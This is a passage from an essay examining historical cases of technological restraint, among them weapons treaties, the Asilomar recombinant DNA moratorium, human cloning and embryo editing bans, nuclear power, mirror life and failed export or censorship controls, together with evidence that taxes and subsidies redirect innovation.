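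His example is Ukraine, which became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and a much stronger neighbour. The share of Ukrainians who wanted to keep an arsenal rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993. But the most recent countries to seek nuclear weapons were North Korea, Iran and Iraq, and Ukraine, as a new European state, did not want to be associated with them. Many officials argued that giving up the weapons was the best way to raise Ukraine's standing. Parliament voted to join the treaty in November 1994, and the last warheads left in 1996.

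Prestige was only part of the reason Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies offered money and threatened to withhold aid, although Sagan thinks the treaty made these offers and threats easier to arrange and easier for Ukrainians to accept. Moscow still controlled the missiles' launch codes. Russia, Britain and the United States also promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, a promise Russia broke in 2014 and 2022.

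Two years after Sagan's article, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, and crowds in both countries celebrated. The United States imposed sanctions on India, but in 2008 it signed an agreement to supply India with civilian nuclear technology. The change in prestige was therefore only partial. It seems to have had more influence on countries that wanted to be accepted by the West than on those whose citizens admired the bomb.

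Restraint over nuclear weapons may be fading. SIPRI reports that influential people, including some world leaders, now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. A SIPRI researcher told the German broadcaster DW that Finland and Sweden, long known for supporting disarmament, have drastically changed their nuclear policies since Russia invaded Ukraine and they joined NATO.

Countries will probably always compete for status, but what gives a country status depends on what other countries admire, and that can change within a generation. Powerful countries have a lot of influence over what others admire, but using it is awkward for them. When the United States promises to defend an ally with nuclear weapons, the ally has less need for its own, but other countries also see that great powers rely on the bomb.

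### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whether or not other countries did the same. American scientists had worked on these weapons for more than 25 years. Field trials in the 1960s had suggested that germs sprayed from an aircraft could infect people over a very large area, so the weapons would probably have worked.

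Nixon said that the effects of biological weapons were unpredictable and might be impossible to control. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had given officials a more self-interested reason to give them up. Few countries could afford nuclear weapons, but germs were cheap, so if the United States perfected biological weapons, it would show poorer countries how to kill on the same scale. Nixon also had nuclear weapons as an alternative. According to his speechwriter William Safire, he said privately that he would use them to answer a germ attack.

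In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It set up no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme. It hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on weapons that used anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who had done much to bring about the American decision, at first found this plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team there and found that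 most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

AI Impacts gives the Soviet programme as its best example of a government secretly doing something that almost everyone condemned. The programme continued partly because Soviet scientists did not believe the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's announcement was a trick. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991 and finding no weapons programme. As with the missile gap, one side was partly racing against a rival that did not exist, and inspections might have corrected the mistake much earlier.

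Biological weapons programmes are hard to detect through inspections because a tank that grows anthrax can also grow a harmless microbe for a vaccine, whereas a uranium enrichment plant is large and has few other uses. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence research. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor.

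Sandberg thinks the taboo against biological weapons still seems to limit their spread, and no country admits to having them. The Soviet case shows that a treaty without inspections can fail to restrain a major power for almost twenty years. But the United States kept its promise, and it neither lost the Cold War nor suffered a Soviet biological attack. It could hold back because it had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but continued its biological weapons program, so a good substitute makes restraint easier but doesn't guarantee it.

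### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and aim weapons, and a similar device can permanently blind a person. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising a laser weapon that could do this, and the US Army was developing another. On 13 October that year, governments adopted a protocol that bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and it took effect in 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by Sandberg, said this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that governments had banned a militarily useful weapon before its use on the battlefield.

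The Red Cross and the Swedish government had campaigned for the ban on blinding lasers because they thought it cruel to take away soldiers' sight for life. Governments also worried about their own troops. Laser weapons would be small and fairly cheap, so enemies and terrorists would soon have had them too, and might have aimed them at pilots.

The protocol has no inspectors, and it would be hard to tell a factory that makes blinding lasers from one that makes rangefinders. But an army that used blinding lasers widely would leave many blind survivors, so it could not easily hide their use. There has been no confirmed large-scale use. North Korea, which has not joined the protocol, reportedly pointed a Chinese blinding laser at American helicopters in 2003 without injuring the crews. Countries have also developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which Sandberg says may partly get around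 the ban.

The ban has lasted for three decades and covers a weapon that engineers had already built. But armies gave up little by accepting it, because they have many other ways to put an enemy soldier out of action, so Barnett and colleagues would not count it. The pessimists' fifth step, however, is about agreements in general, and this one has held with almost no enforcement.

### What has changed by 2026

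Countries exploded more than 2,000 nuclear devices between 1945 and 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. The treaty has never taken effect. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons since 1996, and North Korea's last test was in 2017.

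This restraint came under pressure in October 2025, when Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) explains why the order was unclear. The Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and it has many ways to do so without a nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant missiles. Experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and catch up with what it knows. The United States gains a lot when nobody tests, because it has already carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45.

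The Americans also have a partial substitute for explosive tests. nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a fusion plant under construction in New Mexico. The plant is supposed to subject weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast by the end of the decade.

American officials suspect China of secretly testing nuclear weapons. A country can make a small nuclear explosion harder to detect by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the tremor that reaches distant instruments. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA, the agency that looks after American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to learn how to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick,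 2026) connects the experiment to the allegations about China. If the allegations are true, China is breaking the spirit of a treaty it signed, but it is also limiting itself to explosions small enough to hide, and it learns less from these than it would from full-scale tests.

Limits on the number of weapons have fared worse. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each country inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. SIPRI reports that both countries' stockpiles stayed fairly stable in 2025, but it expects the two countries to deploy more warheads in coming years. The total number of warheads in the world has fallen since the Cold War because the two countries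 were dismantling old ones, but it will probably start to rise.

Nuclear arms limits are harder to agree on partly because China is now a third serious competitor. It has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, which American supporters of a larger arsenal use as an argument. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile, but a limit between the United States and Russia is less attractive to both if China is free to ignore it. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is pressing for American and Chinese officials to visit each other's nuclear sites, which would be a modest start.

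Landmines are the clearest case of states giving up a weapon they had. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty that bans mines designed to go off when a person steps on them. Campaigners had persuaded governments that these mines kill and maim civilians for decades after a war. Members report their stocks every year, but the treaty has no permanent inspectorate. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

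Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. They all border Russia, which has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Ukraine cannot legally leave while it is at war, so it declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

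These withdrawals support part of the argument from competition. The five countries accepted the ban when they felt fairly safe and dropped it when they came to fear an invasion, much as Dafoe's theory would predict. But most members are further from Russia and have stayed. No country has withdrawn from the bans on biological weapons or blinding lasers, probably because few generals think they need such weapons. Agreements to forgo a weapon seem most fragile when it would help a country against an enemy it expects to fight.

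An agreement to give up a weapon can have effects that last after the agreement ends. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 40 million mines. Finland destroyed about a million, and will have to make or buy new ones before it can lay them along its border.

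## Civilian technologies that were stopped, slowed or let through

Agreements to hold back should be easier to keep in civilian research than among armies, because less is at stake. A biologist who gives up an experiment may lose a discovery, a patent or a career, whereas Finland might risk an invasion by giving up its landmines. But thousands of laboratories and companies may be able to break a civilian agreement, while only a few dozen governments could build nuclear weapons.

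### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. This would have involved making recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. Bacteria copy the DNA they carry when they divide, so the experiment might have given researchers a plentiful supply of the genes. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut. When Mertz described her plan on a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might spread cancer. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn.

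*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes what Berg and Mertz lost as a result. In 1972 Mertz found that a certain enzyme cuts DNA so that the ends can stick together again, which made it easy to join DNA from different sources. She made molecules that might have let her be the first to clone a gene (get cells to make copies of it), but she sterilised them instead of putting them into bacteria. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, cloned frog genes with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Berg learned of the experiment only afterwards and was upset that his group had lost priority. Stanford's patent application named only Cohen and Boyer as inventors, and their patents eventually earned the two universities about $250 million.

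Mertz was therefore easy to replace, as the argument's third step predicts, but the people who replaced her did a different experiment. Morrow chose frog genes partly because they were less likely to be dangerous than tumour virus genes. Mertz's decision did little to delay gene cloning, but it may have helped make the first experiments safer.

Some biologists thought such caution excessive. At a conference in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. James Watson replied that the dead might be people who had nothing to do with the research and would get none of the fame (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The exchange is a clear example of scientists arguing about the risk their own competition posed to other people.

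In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Watson, Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied.

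About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. On the third evening, lawyers warned them that they might be liable for accidents and that government agencies might step in. The organisers worked through the night on a set of rules, and the next morning all but four or five people voted for it. Watson and Cohen were among those opposed. The following day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research in the United States, adopted the rules provisionally. The moratorium had lasted seven months.

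Formal guidelines followed in 1976. They required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out for the riskiest experiments they allowed. Some of these experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never passed a law, but the NIH could stop funding anyone who disobeyed. It did not relax the rules much until the end of 1978, by which time the risks looked small. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health.

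Complying with the NIH rules became harder once there was money to be made. By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin. One group, at UCSF, used a ring of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe, and kept working with the resulting material after discovering the mistake. It eventually destroyed the material. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules" among the young scientists there.

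Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, found a legal way round the guidelines, which restricted work with natural human genes. It used an artificial insulin gene that chemists had built from scratch, and won the race in 1978. Yi argues that somebody else might have won without the guidelines. If so, the guidelines changed who made the product and how, but did not prevent it.

Berg thinks the meeting succeeded because the scientists doing the research raised the alarm themselves, before anyone had organised to oppose them. He doubts that the same approach would work for disputes over money or religion. Grace similarly thinks, in Hear This Idea's 2023 interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, that it is easier to slow a technology before particular people expect to make a fortune from it the following year. But some people were already thinking about profits during the moratorium, when Stanford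 applied for its patent in November 1974. Few of the scientists at Asilomar knew about the application, and Berg feared that publicity about it would derail the meeting.

### Cloned and edited babies

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Within two weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people, and dozens of countries later made it a crime. The United States has no national law against it, although some states ban it. Almost thirty years later, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby.

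Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real case of restraint, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. This explains well why countries have not raced to clone people. A government that cloned a brilliant engineer might expect the clone's work to be worth 100 in thirty years. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, that is worth only 23 today, and the clone might choose a different career.

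The reply is much weaker for individuals. The first scientist to clone a baby would have become famous immediately, and a clinic could have charged its first customers within a year. The demand probably exists, since an American company charges about $50,000 to clone a dog. When a company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby, it made headlines around the world without offering any proof. The argument from competition relies on rewards like these, but they haven't been enough to get a baby cloned.

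Competitors do clone animals when the reward comes quickly. In 2016 the Argentine polo player Adolfo Cambiaso won his country's most important tournament riding six clones of the same mare. This supports Barnett and colleagues' view that the speed of the reward matters. But polo players face no prison sentence for cloning a horse, and buyers tolerate failures they would not accept in children. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Scientists did not clone monkeys from body cells until 2017, so human cloning may have been feasible for less time than Barnett and colleagues assume.

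Editing an embryo's genes is easier. A person who develops from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations, which is why most countries with laws on the subject forbid such editing. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the next year. Other scientists condemned him within days, partly because there were already safer ways to protect the children from their father's infection.

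In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It found that he had broken the rules in pursuit of fame and profit. China later made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned embryos. His case shows that one determined scientist can break a widely accepted rule in the hope of being first. But most of his colleagues lost respect for him, and by the end of 2025 no other scientist was known to have done the same.

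This restraint may now be weakening. In 2025 the American company Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, and another, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar plans. That May, international societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Congress already blocks such trials in the United States by forbidding the Food and Drug Administration to consider them, but it has to renew this provision regularly, and a company could move to a country with looser rules.

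For most inherited diseases, parents can already avoid passing on a harmful gene by testing several embryos and choosing one without it, so editing embryos offers most parents little extra. They would have a much stronger reason to want editing if companies learned to make many changes safely, for example to lower the risk of heart disease. We cannot tell from the record so far whether the bans would last if that happened.

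### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered more than 200 nuclear reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, then cancelled about half of them. They placed no new orders between 1979 and 2007. Orders had already collapsed before March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, though people often blame that accident for the decline.

One reason was that utilities had expected demand for electricity to keep growing by about 7 percent a year, which would double it every ten years. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand grew much more slowly. At 2.5 percent a year, it would take 28 years to double, so there were no customers for the electricity from many of the planned reactors.

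Reactors also became far more expensive. Regulators introduced many new safety rules in the 1970s, and builders sometimes had to redo finished work. High interest rates made delays very costly. A utility that borrows $1 billion a year for six years at 10 percent interest owes about $8.5 billion when the plant opens. If delays spread the same $6 billion over twelve years, it owes about $11.8 billion.

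The effects of regulation and poor management are hard to separate. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect expenses such as supervising workers caused more than half of the rise in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of the extra supervision may itself have been a response to regulation. The cost of the building that encloses the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. In South Korea, costs fell as companies repeated similar designs, so expensive reactors were not inevitable.

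Utilities that dropped nuclear power because coal or gas was cheaper did not give up an advantage. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that the American case is weak evidence about whether people can resist a technology that has no good substitute. Austria is a better example of restraint. It had finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf when 50.5 percent of voters rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, and the reactor has never produced electricity. Austria could get much of its electricity from hydropower, but it still gave up a plant it had already paid for.

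Restraint can also do harm. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, after more than a decade of phasing them out. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that replacing nuclear power, largely with coal, was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. This estimate leaves out climate damage, and the accidents Germany may have avoided are hard to value.

Interest in nuclear power has revived because data centres need a great deal of electricity and governments want cleaner sources of it. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050.

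Faster approval will not necessarily make construction cheap. Two reactors in Georgia that opened in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. But the revival suggests that when demand rises enough, companies and governments reconsider a technology they had turned away from.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in a left-handed or right-handed form, like gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks it may become possible in ten to thirty years.

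Scientists once found the idea of mirror life attractive. As *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed mirror organisms as the basis of a separate industrial biology that ordinary germs could not infect. They expected mirror life not to interfere with natural life. But viruses and predators that cannot attack a mirror bacterium cannot control its numbers. Immune systems might also fail to recognise it, so it could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants.

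In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was much smaller than it seemed. An accompanying 299-page technical report recommended that funders not support mirror life research and that scientists pause it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror life themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up a publicly funded project on a mirror cell.

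The warning has had considerable influence. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman knew of nobody still trying to make mirror bacteria when they wrote *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025), and BBC Science Focus reported the same in July 2026. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. But the main British research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse, and one biosecurity expert was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium at once.

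Scientists have given up relatively little so far. *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), from the World Health Organization, explains that the main benefit of mirror bacteria would be making mirror molecules, some of which could make longer-lasting drugs. Chemists can already make such molecules without the bacteria, and may be able to make enough for medical use.

Decisions are harder for research that is useful in itself but brings mirror life closer. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could help produce drugs, but it is also one of the most important missing parts of a mirror bacterium. Some scientists want to forbid it, and others have not agreed on where to set the limit. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from the science-diplomacy organisation GESDA, describes a Geneva meeting where Gérard Escher,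 a GESDA adviser, argued for clear, narrow limits instead of sweeping global rules that try to anticipate every danger.

Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that an effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce mirror bacteria sooner. Few laboratories could raise that much, but many governments and some individuals could. Researchers turned down by a few large funders may find another, so Cuéllar and colleagues want as many funders as possible to commit to refusing. The agreement is only two years old, and no one has yet tested it with an offer of that size.

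### Controls that failed

Barnett and colleagues give three examples of governments that failed to control a useful technology. The first is Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery. Parliament began to ban exports of textile machines in the 1770s, before the early nineteenth-century date they give, and had forbidden skilled workers to emigrate even earlier. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States without telling the authorities his trade. He rebuilt the machines largely from memory, and his mill in Rhode Island was spinning cotton by the end of 1790.

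Richard Arkwright patented the spinning machine in 1769, and Americans took about twenty years to copy it successfully. The ban may have caused some of this delay, but a war and a shortage of skilled mechanics also contributed. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 and ended the last restrictions on machinery in 1843, partly because British machine makers wanted to sell abroad.

Censors had a similar problem with printing. Martin Luther's writings probably sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. The Holy Roman Emperor banned them in 1521, but some rulers of Germany's hundreds of territories protected Luther and his printers. In January 1535 King Francis I of France forbade all printing after Protestants put out pamphlets attacking the Catholic Mass, but suspended the ban within weeks.

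Censorship worked better where one authority enforced it consistently. In Spain, the Inquisition searched bookshops, and Protestantism never gained many followers. But the Inquisition also punished heretics, so censorship may not be the only reason. In the Ottoman Empire, Muslims did not open a press for books in Arabic script until the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether this was because the sultans had banned such presses or because few readers wanted printed books. Either way, printing spread much more slowly there than in Germany, even though it was very useful.

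The third example is the American limits on exporting encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. His supporters also published the program's code as a book, which they could export legally, and people overseas scanned it into computers.

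American companies could generally export encryption software only if it used short keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student tried enough of them in eight days to read a message protected by Netscape's browser. Each extra bit doubles the work, so he could not have broken a much longer key this way. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while the authorities held copies of the keys, but hardly anyone bought it. The government lifted most of the export limits in January 2000.

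These limits did not stop encryption, but they made it less secure even after they ended. Many programs kept supporting the weak keys to communicate with older software, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could make websites use them.

### Comparing successes and failures

The table sets out the features that might explain why some of these attempts lasted longer than others.

| | Who could do it | Could others see it? | Cost of entry | Advantage to users | Stigma | Result |
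|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Hundreds of laboratories | Only with reporting | Low | Large, within a few years | Brief | Seven-month pause, then rules |
| Cloned or edited babies | Laboratories with fertility clinics | Often only after birth | Moderate | Quick fame, slow benefits | Strong | One known breach |
| Nuclear power in the US | Dozens of utilities | Yes | Very high | Modest, after years | Moderate | Few new reactors for decades |
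| Mirror life | A few laboratories | Partly, through grants and papers | Very high | Small and distant | Growing | No known attempts since the warning |
| Textile machinery | Thousands of skilled workers | Rarely | Moderate | Large, within a few years | Little | Spread despite the ban |
| Printing | Printers in hundreds of towns | Presses yes, authors often not | Moderate | Large and immediate | Among opponents | Spread widely, with local limits |
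| Encryption | Anyone with a computer | Rarely | Almost nothing | Immediate | Little | Spread despite the limits |

High costs made restraint easier but were not essential. Recombinant DNA research was cheap, and scientists still complied, because most of them depended on the same funder and cared what their colleagues thought. Visibility mattered less than one might expect, because an embryologist can work in secret but has to tell people about the work to become famous, as He Jiankui did. This makes a scientist who wants status easier to deter, in this respect, than a smuggler who only wants money.

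How quickly a technology gave its users an advantage fits the outcomes best. Users of machinery, printing and encryption all benefited quickly, and governments failed to contain these technologies. Recombinant DNA was also expected to bring large benefits, and its moratorium was short. None of these cases shows people giving up a technology for decades when it offered quick and overwhelming advantages, so they don't refute Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim.

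But these failed controls are poor evidence about whether agreements last, because hardly anyone had agreed to them. Britain kept using the spinning machines it tried to deny to others. Zimmermann and Luther's printers thought they were spreading something good and had nothing to gain by stopping. Berg and Adamala, by contrast, feared an accident that could have harmed everyone, including them. A shared danger like that gives a technology's users a reason to cooperate that users of spinning machines did not have.

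Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially since people discuss them because they are striking. Suppose somebody compared them on 20 features that were independent of each other, each as likely to be present as absent, and that none had any effect. There would still be a 27 percent chance that at least one feature perfectly separated the successes from the failures. The cases are enough to refute the claim that every agreement to hold back soon collapses, but we cannot use them to estimate how often such agreements succeed.

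We also don't know which way the selection biases the sample. Writers look for successes or failures depending on whether they favour restraint or think it hopeless. Successes are also easier to overlook, as Maas warned about rejected weapons. Grace's interviewer gave the example of new recreational drugs, which many chemists could probably invent but few try to.

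## Steering invention by changing what it earns

Berg's moratorium and Britain's ban on exporting machinery were meant to stop people from doing specific things. A government can instead leave people free to invent what they like and change how much each invention earns. If people invent to win status, income and prestige, which is the argument's first step, changing those earnings should change what they invent.

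### How a tax can redirect research

Economists call this directed technical change. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built a model in which scientists choose every year between improving clean machines and improving dirty ones, which pollute. They choose whichever pays better, and they start from the best machines that earlier scientists left behind. If buyers switch easily between the two kinds, the better machines have a larger market, so improving them further pays more. Leaving aside differences in how hard the research is, the profit from clean research divided by the profit from dirty research is roughly

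(*C*/*D*)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here *C* and *D* are the quality of clean and dirty machines, α is the share of income that goes to machines rather than workers, and ε measures how easily buyers switch.

Suppose that α is one-third and ε is 3, that clean engines are 60 percent as good as dirty ones, and that a year of research improves either kind by 10 percent. Clean research then earns 51 for every 100 that dirty research earns, so all researchers work on dirty engines and the gap widens. A tax that takes half the profit from dirty research is just enough to make them switch. Six years later, clean engines are better than dirty ones, and the government can abolish the tax because clean research now earns more than dirty research even without it.

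If the government waits ten years, it needs a much higher tax for much longer:

| | Tax now | Tax in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of dirty engines | 100 | 259 |
| Quality of clean engines | 60 | 60 |
| Profit from clean research for every 100 from dirty | 51 | 14 |
| Tax needed on dirty profit | 50% | 86% |
| Years until clean engines are better | 6 | 16 |

Acemoglu and colleagues find that a temporary tax is enough only if buyers switch easily between clean and dirty products. If buyers switch less readily, the policy has to be permanent, and if they need both kinds of product together, only an end to economic growth can prevent an environmental disaster. They also recommend combining a pollution tax with subsidies for clean research, because a tax high enough to both cut pollution and redirect research would do unnecessary economic damage. The scientists in their model can change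 fields without losing any of their skills, so the model probably makes redirecting research look easier than it is.

### What fuel prices do to patents

The oil crises of the 1970s were a test of whether higher prices redirect research. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to study 11 technologies that save energy or produce it in new ways. Inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. A 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually raised the 11 technologies' share of patents by about 3.5 percent, and more than half of this effect came within five years. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found almost the same response, 3.4 percent, in the number of green inventions across 18 rich countries over 30 years.

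But patenting in most of these fields peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes the early peak to inventors having used up the easier discoveries. Accumulated knowledge can therefore make further research harder as well as more rewarding, so it may keep researchers in a field less reliably than it does in the model.

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on cars. Its data cover 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. Aghion and colleagues counted patents for petrol and diesel engines as dirty, and those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean. Fuel taxes changed at different times in different countries, so a company that expected to sell mainly in Germany faced different incentives from one that expected to sell mainly in the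 United States. Aghion and colleagues estimated each company's likely markets from where it had patented before 1986, so later inventions could not affect the estimate.

When a company faced fuel prices 10 percent higher, it produced about 10 percent more clean car patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Companies also tended to keep researching the kind of technology they already knew. A 10 percent larger stock of dirty patents was associated with about 5.6 percent more new dirty patents, but only 1.4 percent more clean ones. In a simulation starting from 2005, clean knowledge overtook dirty knowledge by 2020 if fuel prices rose by 40 percent, but only well after 2030 if they stayed the same. The simulation is a rough projection, and the comparison between companies is much stronger evidence that prices redirect research. Neither shows that anyone will build or buy cars that use the patented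 technology.

Inventors also respond to the details of a rule. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) gives the example of scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from power station smoke. American regulators used to require most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the gas. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing the gas, since nobody gained by exceeding 90 percent. A 1990 law let companies that cut their pollution further sell permits to others. Inventors then took out fewer scrubber patents, but their inventions began to remove more of the gas.

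### Solar power

Aghion and colleagues found no clear effect of public research subsidies on clean car patents. Subsidies seem to have done far more for solar power. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) studied why the cost of solar panels fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, after adjusting for inflation. They calculated how much of the fall came from factors such as silicon, labour and the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity. Research mattered most overall. After 2001, larger factories became almost as important, with a typical factory's annual output growing from 13 to 1,000 megawatts.

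Kavlak and colleagues credit about 60 percent of the fall in the cost of solar panels to policies that created customers for solar power, such as guaranteed prices for the electricity. According to MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power*, government-funded research accounts for roughly another 30 percent. The 60 percent estimate assumes that companies did half of the useful research, and that they did it because these policies had created a market. If private research had contributed nothing, which is unlikely, the policies would still account for about a third of the fall through larger factories and manufacturing experience. But some people would have bought panels without any policy, so even these shares may be too high.

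*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) compares Chinese cities that began subsidising solar companies at different times with similar cities that had not done so. Patenting rose by 64 percent in the subsidising cities, and the increase lasted. Some of the subsidising cities' growth came at the expense of companies elsewhere in China, but those companies gained more than they lost by learning from the new research. *Ray of Hope?* also uses a model of the whole industry to estimate that the subsidies explain 40 to 50 percent of the change in solar prices and innovation between 2004 and 2020. Each $1 of subsidy brought Chinese citizens about $1.65 in benefits, not counting any environmental benefits. Research subsidies gave the best value.

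Cheaper panels may have slowed the development of better ones. ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) reports that patenting and research spending relative to sales dropped sharply in the solar industry after Chinese production surged. This could be true even if Chinese cities patented more, because their exports could have driven foreign competitors out of business. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues say the effect on innovation in the rest of the world is still an open question.

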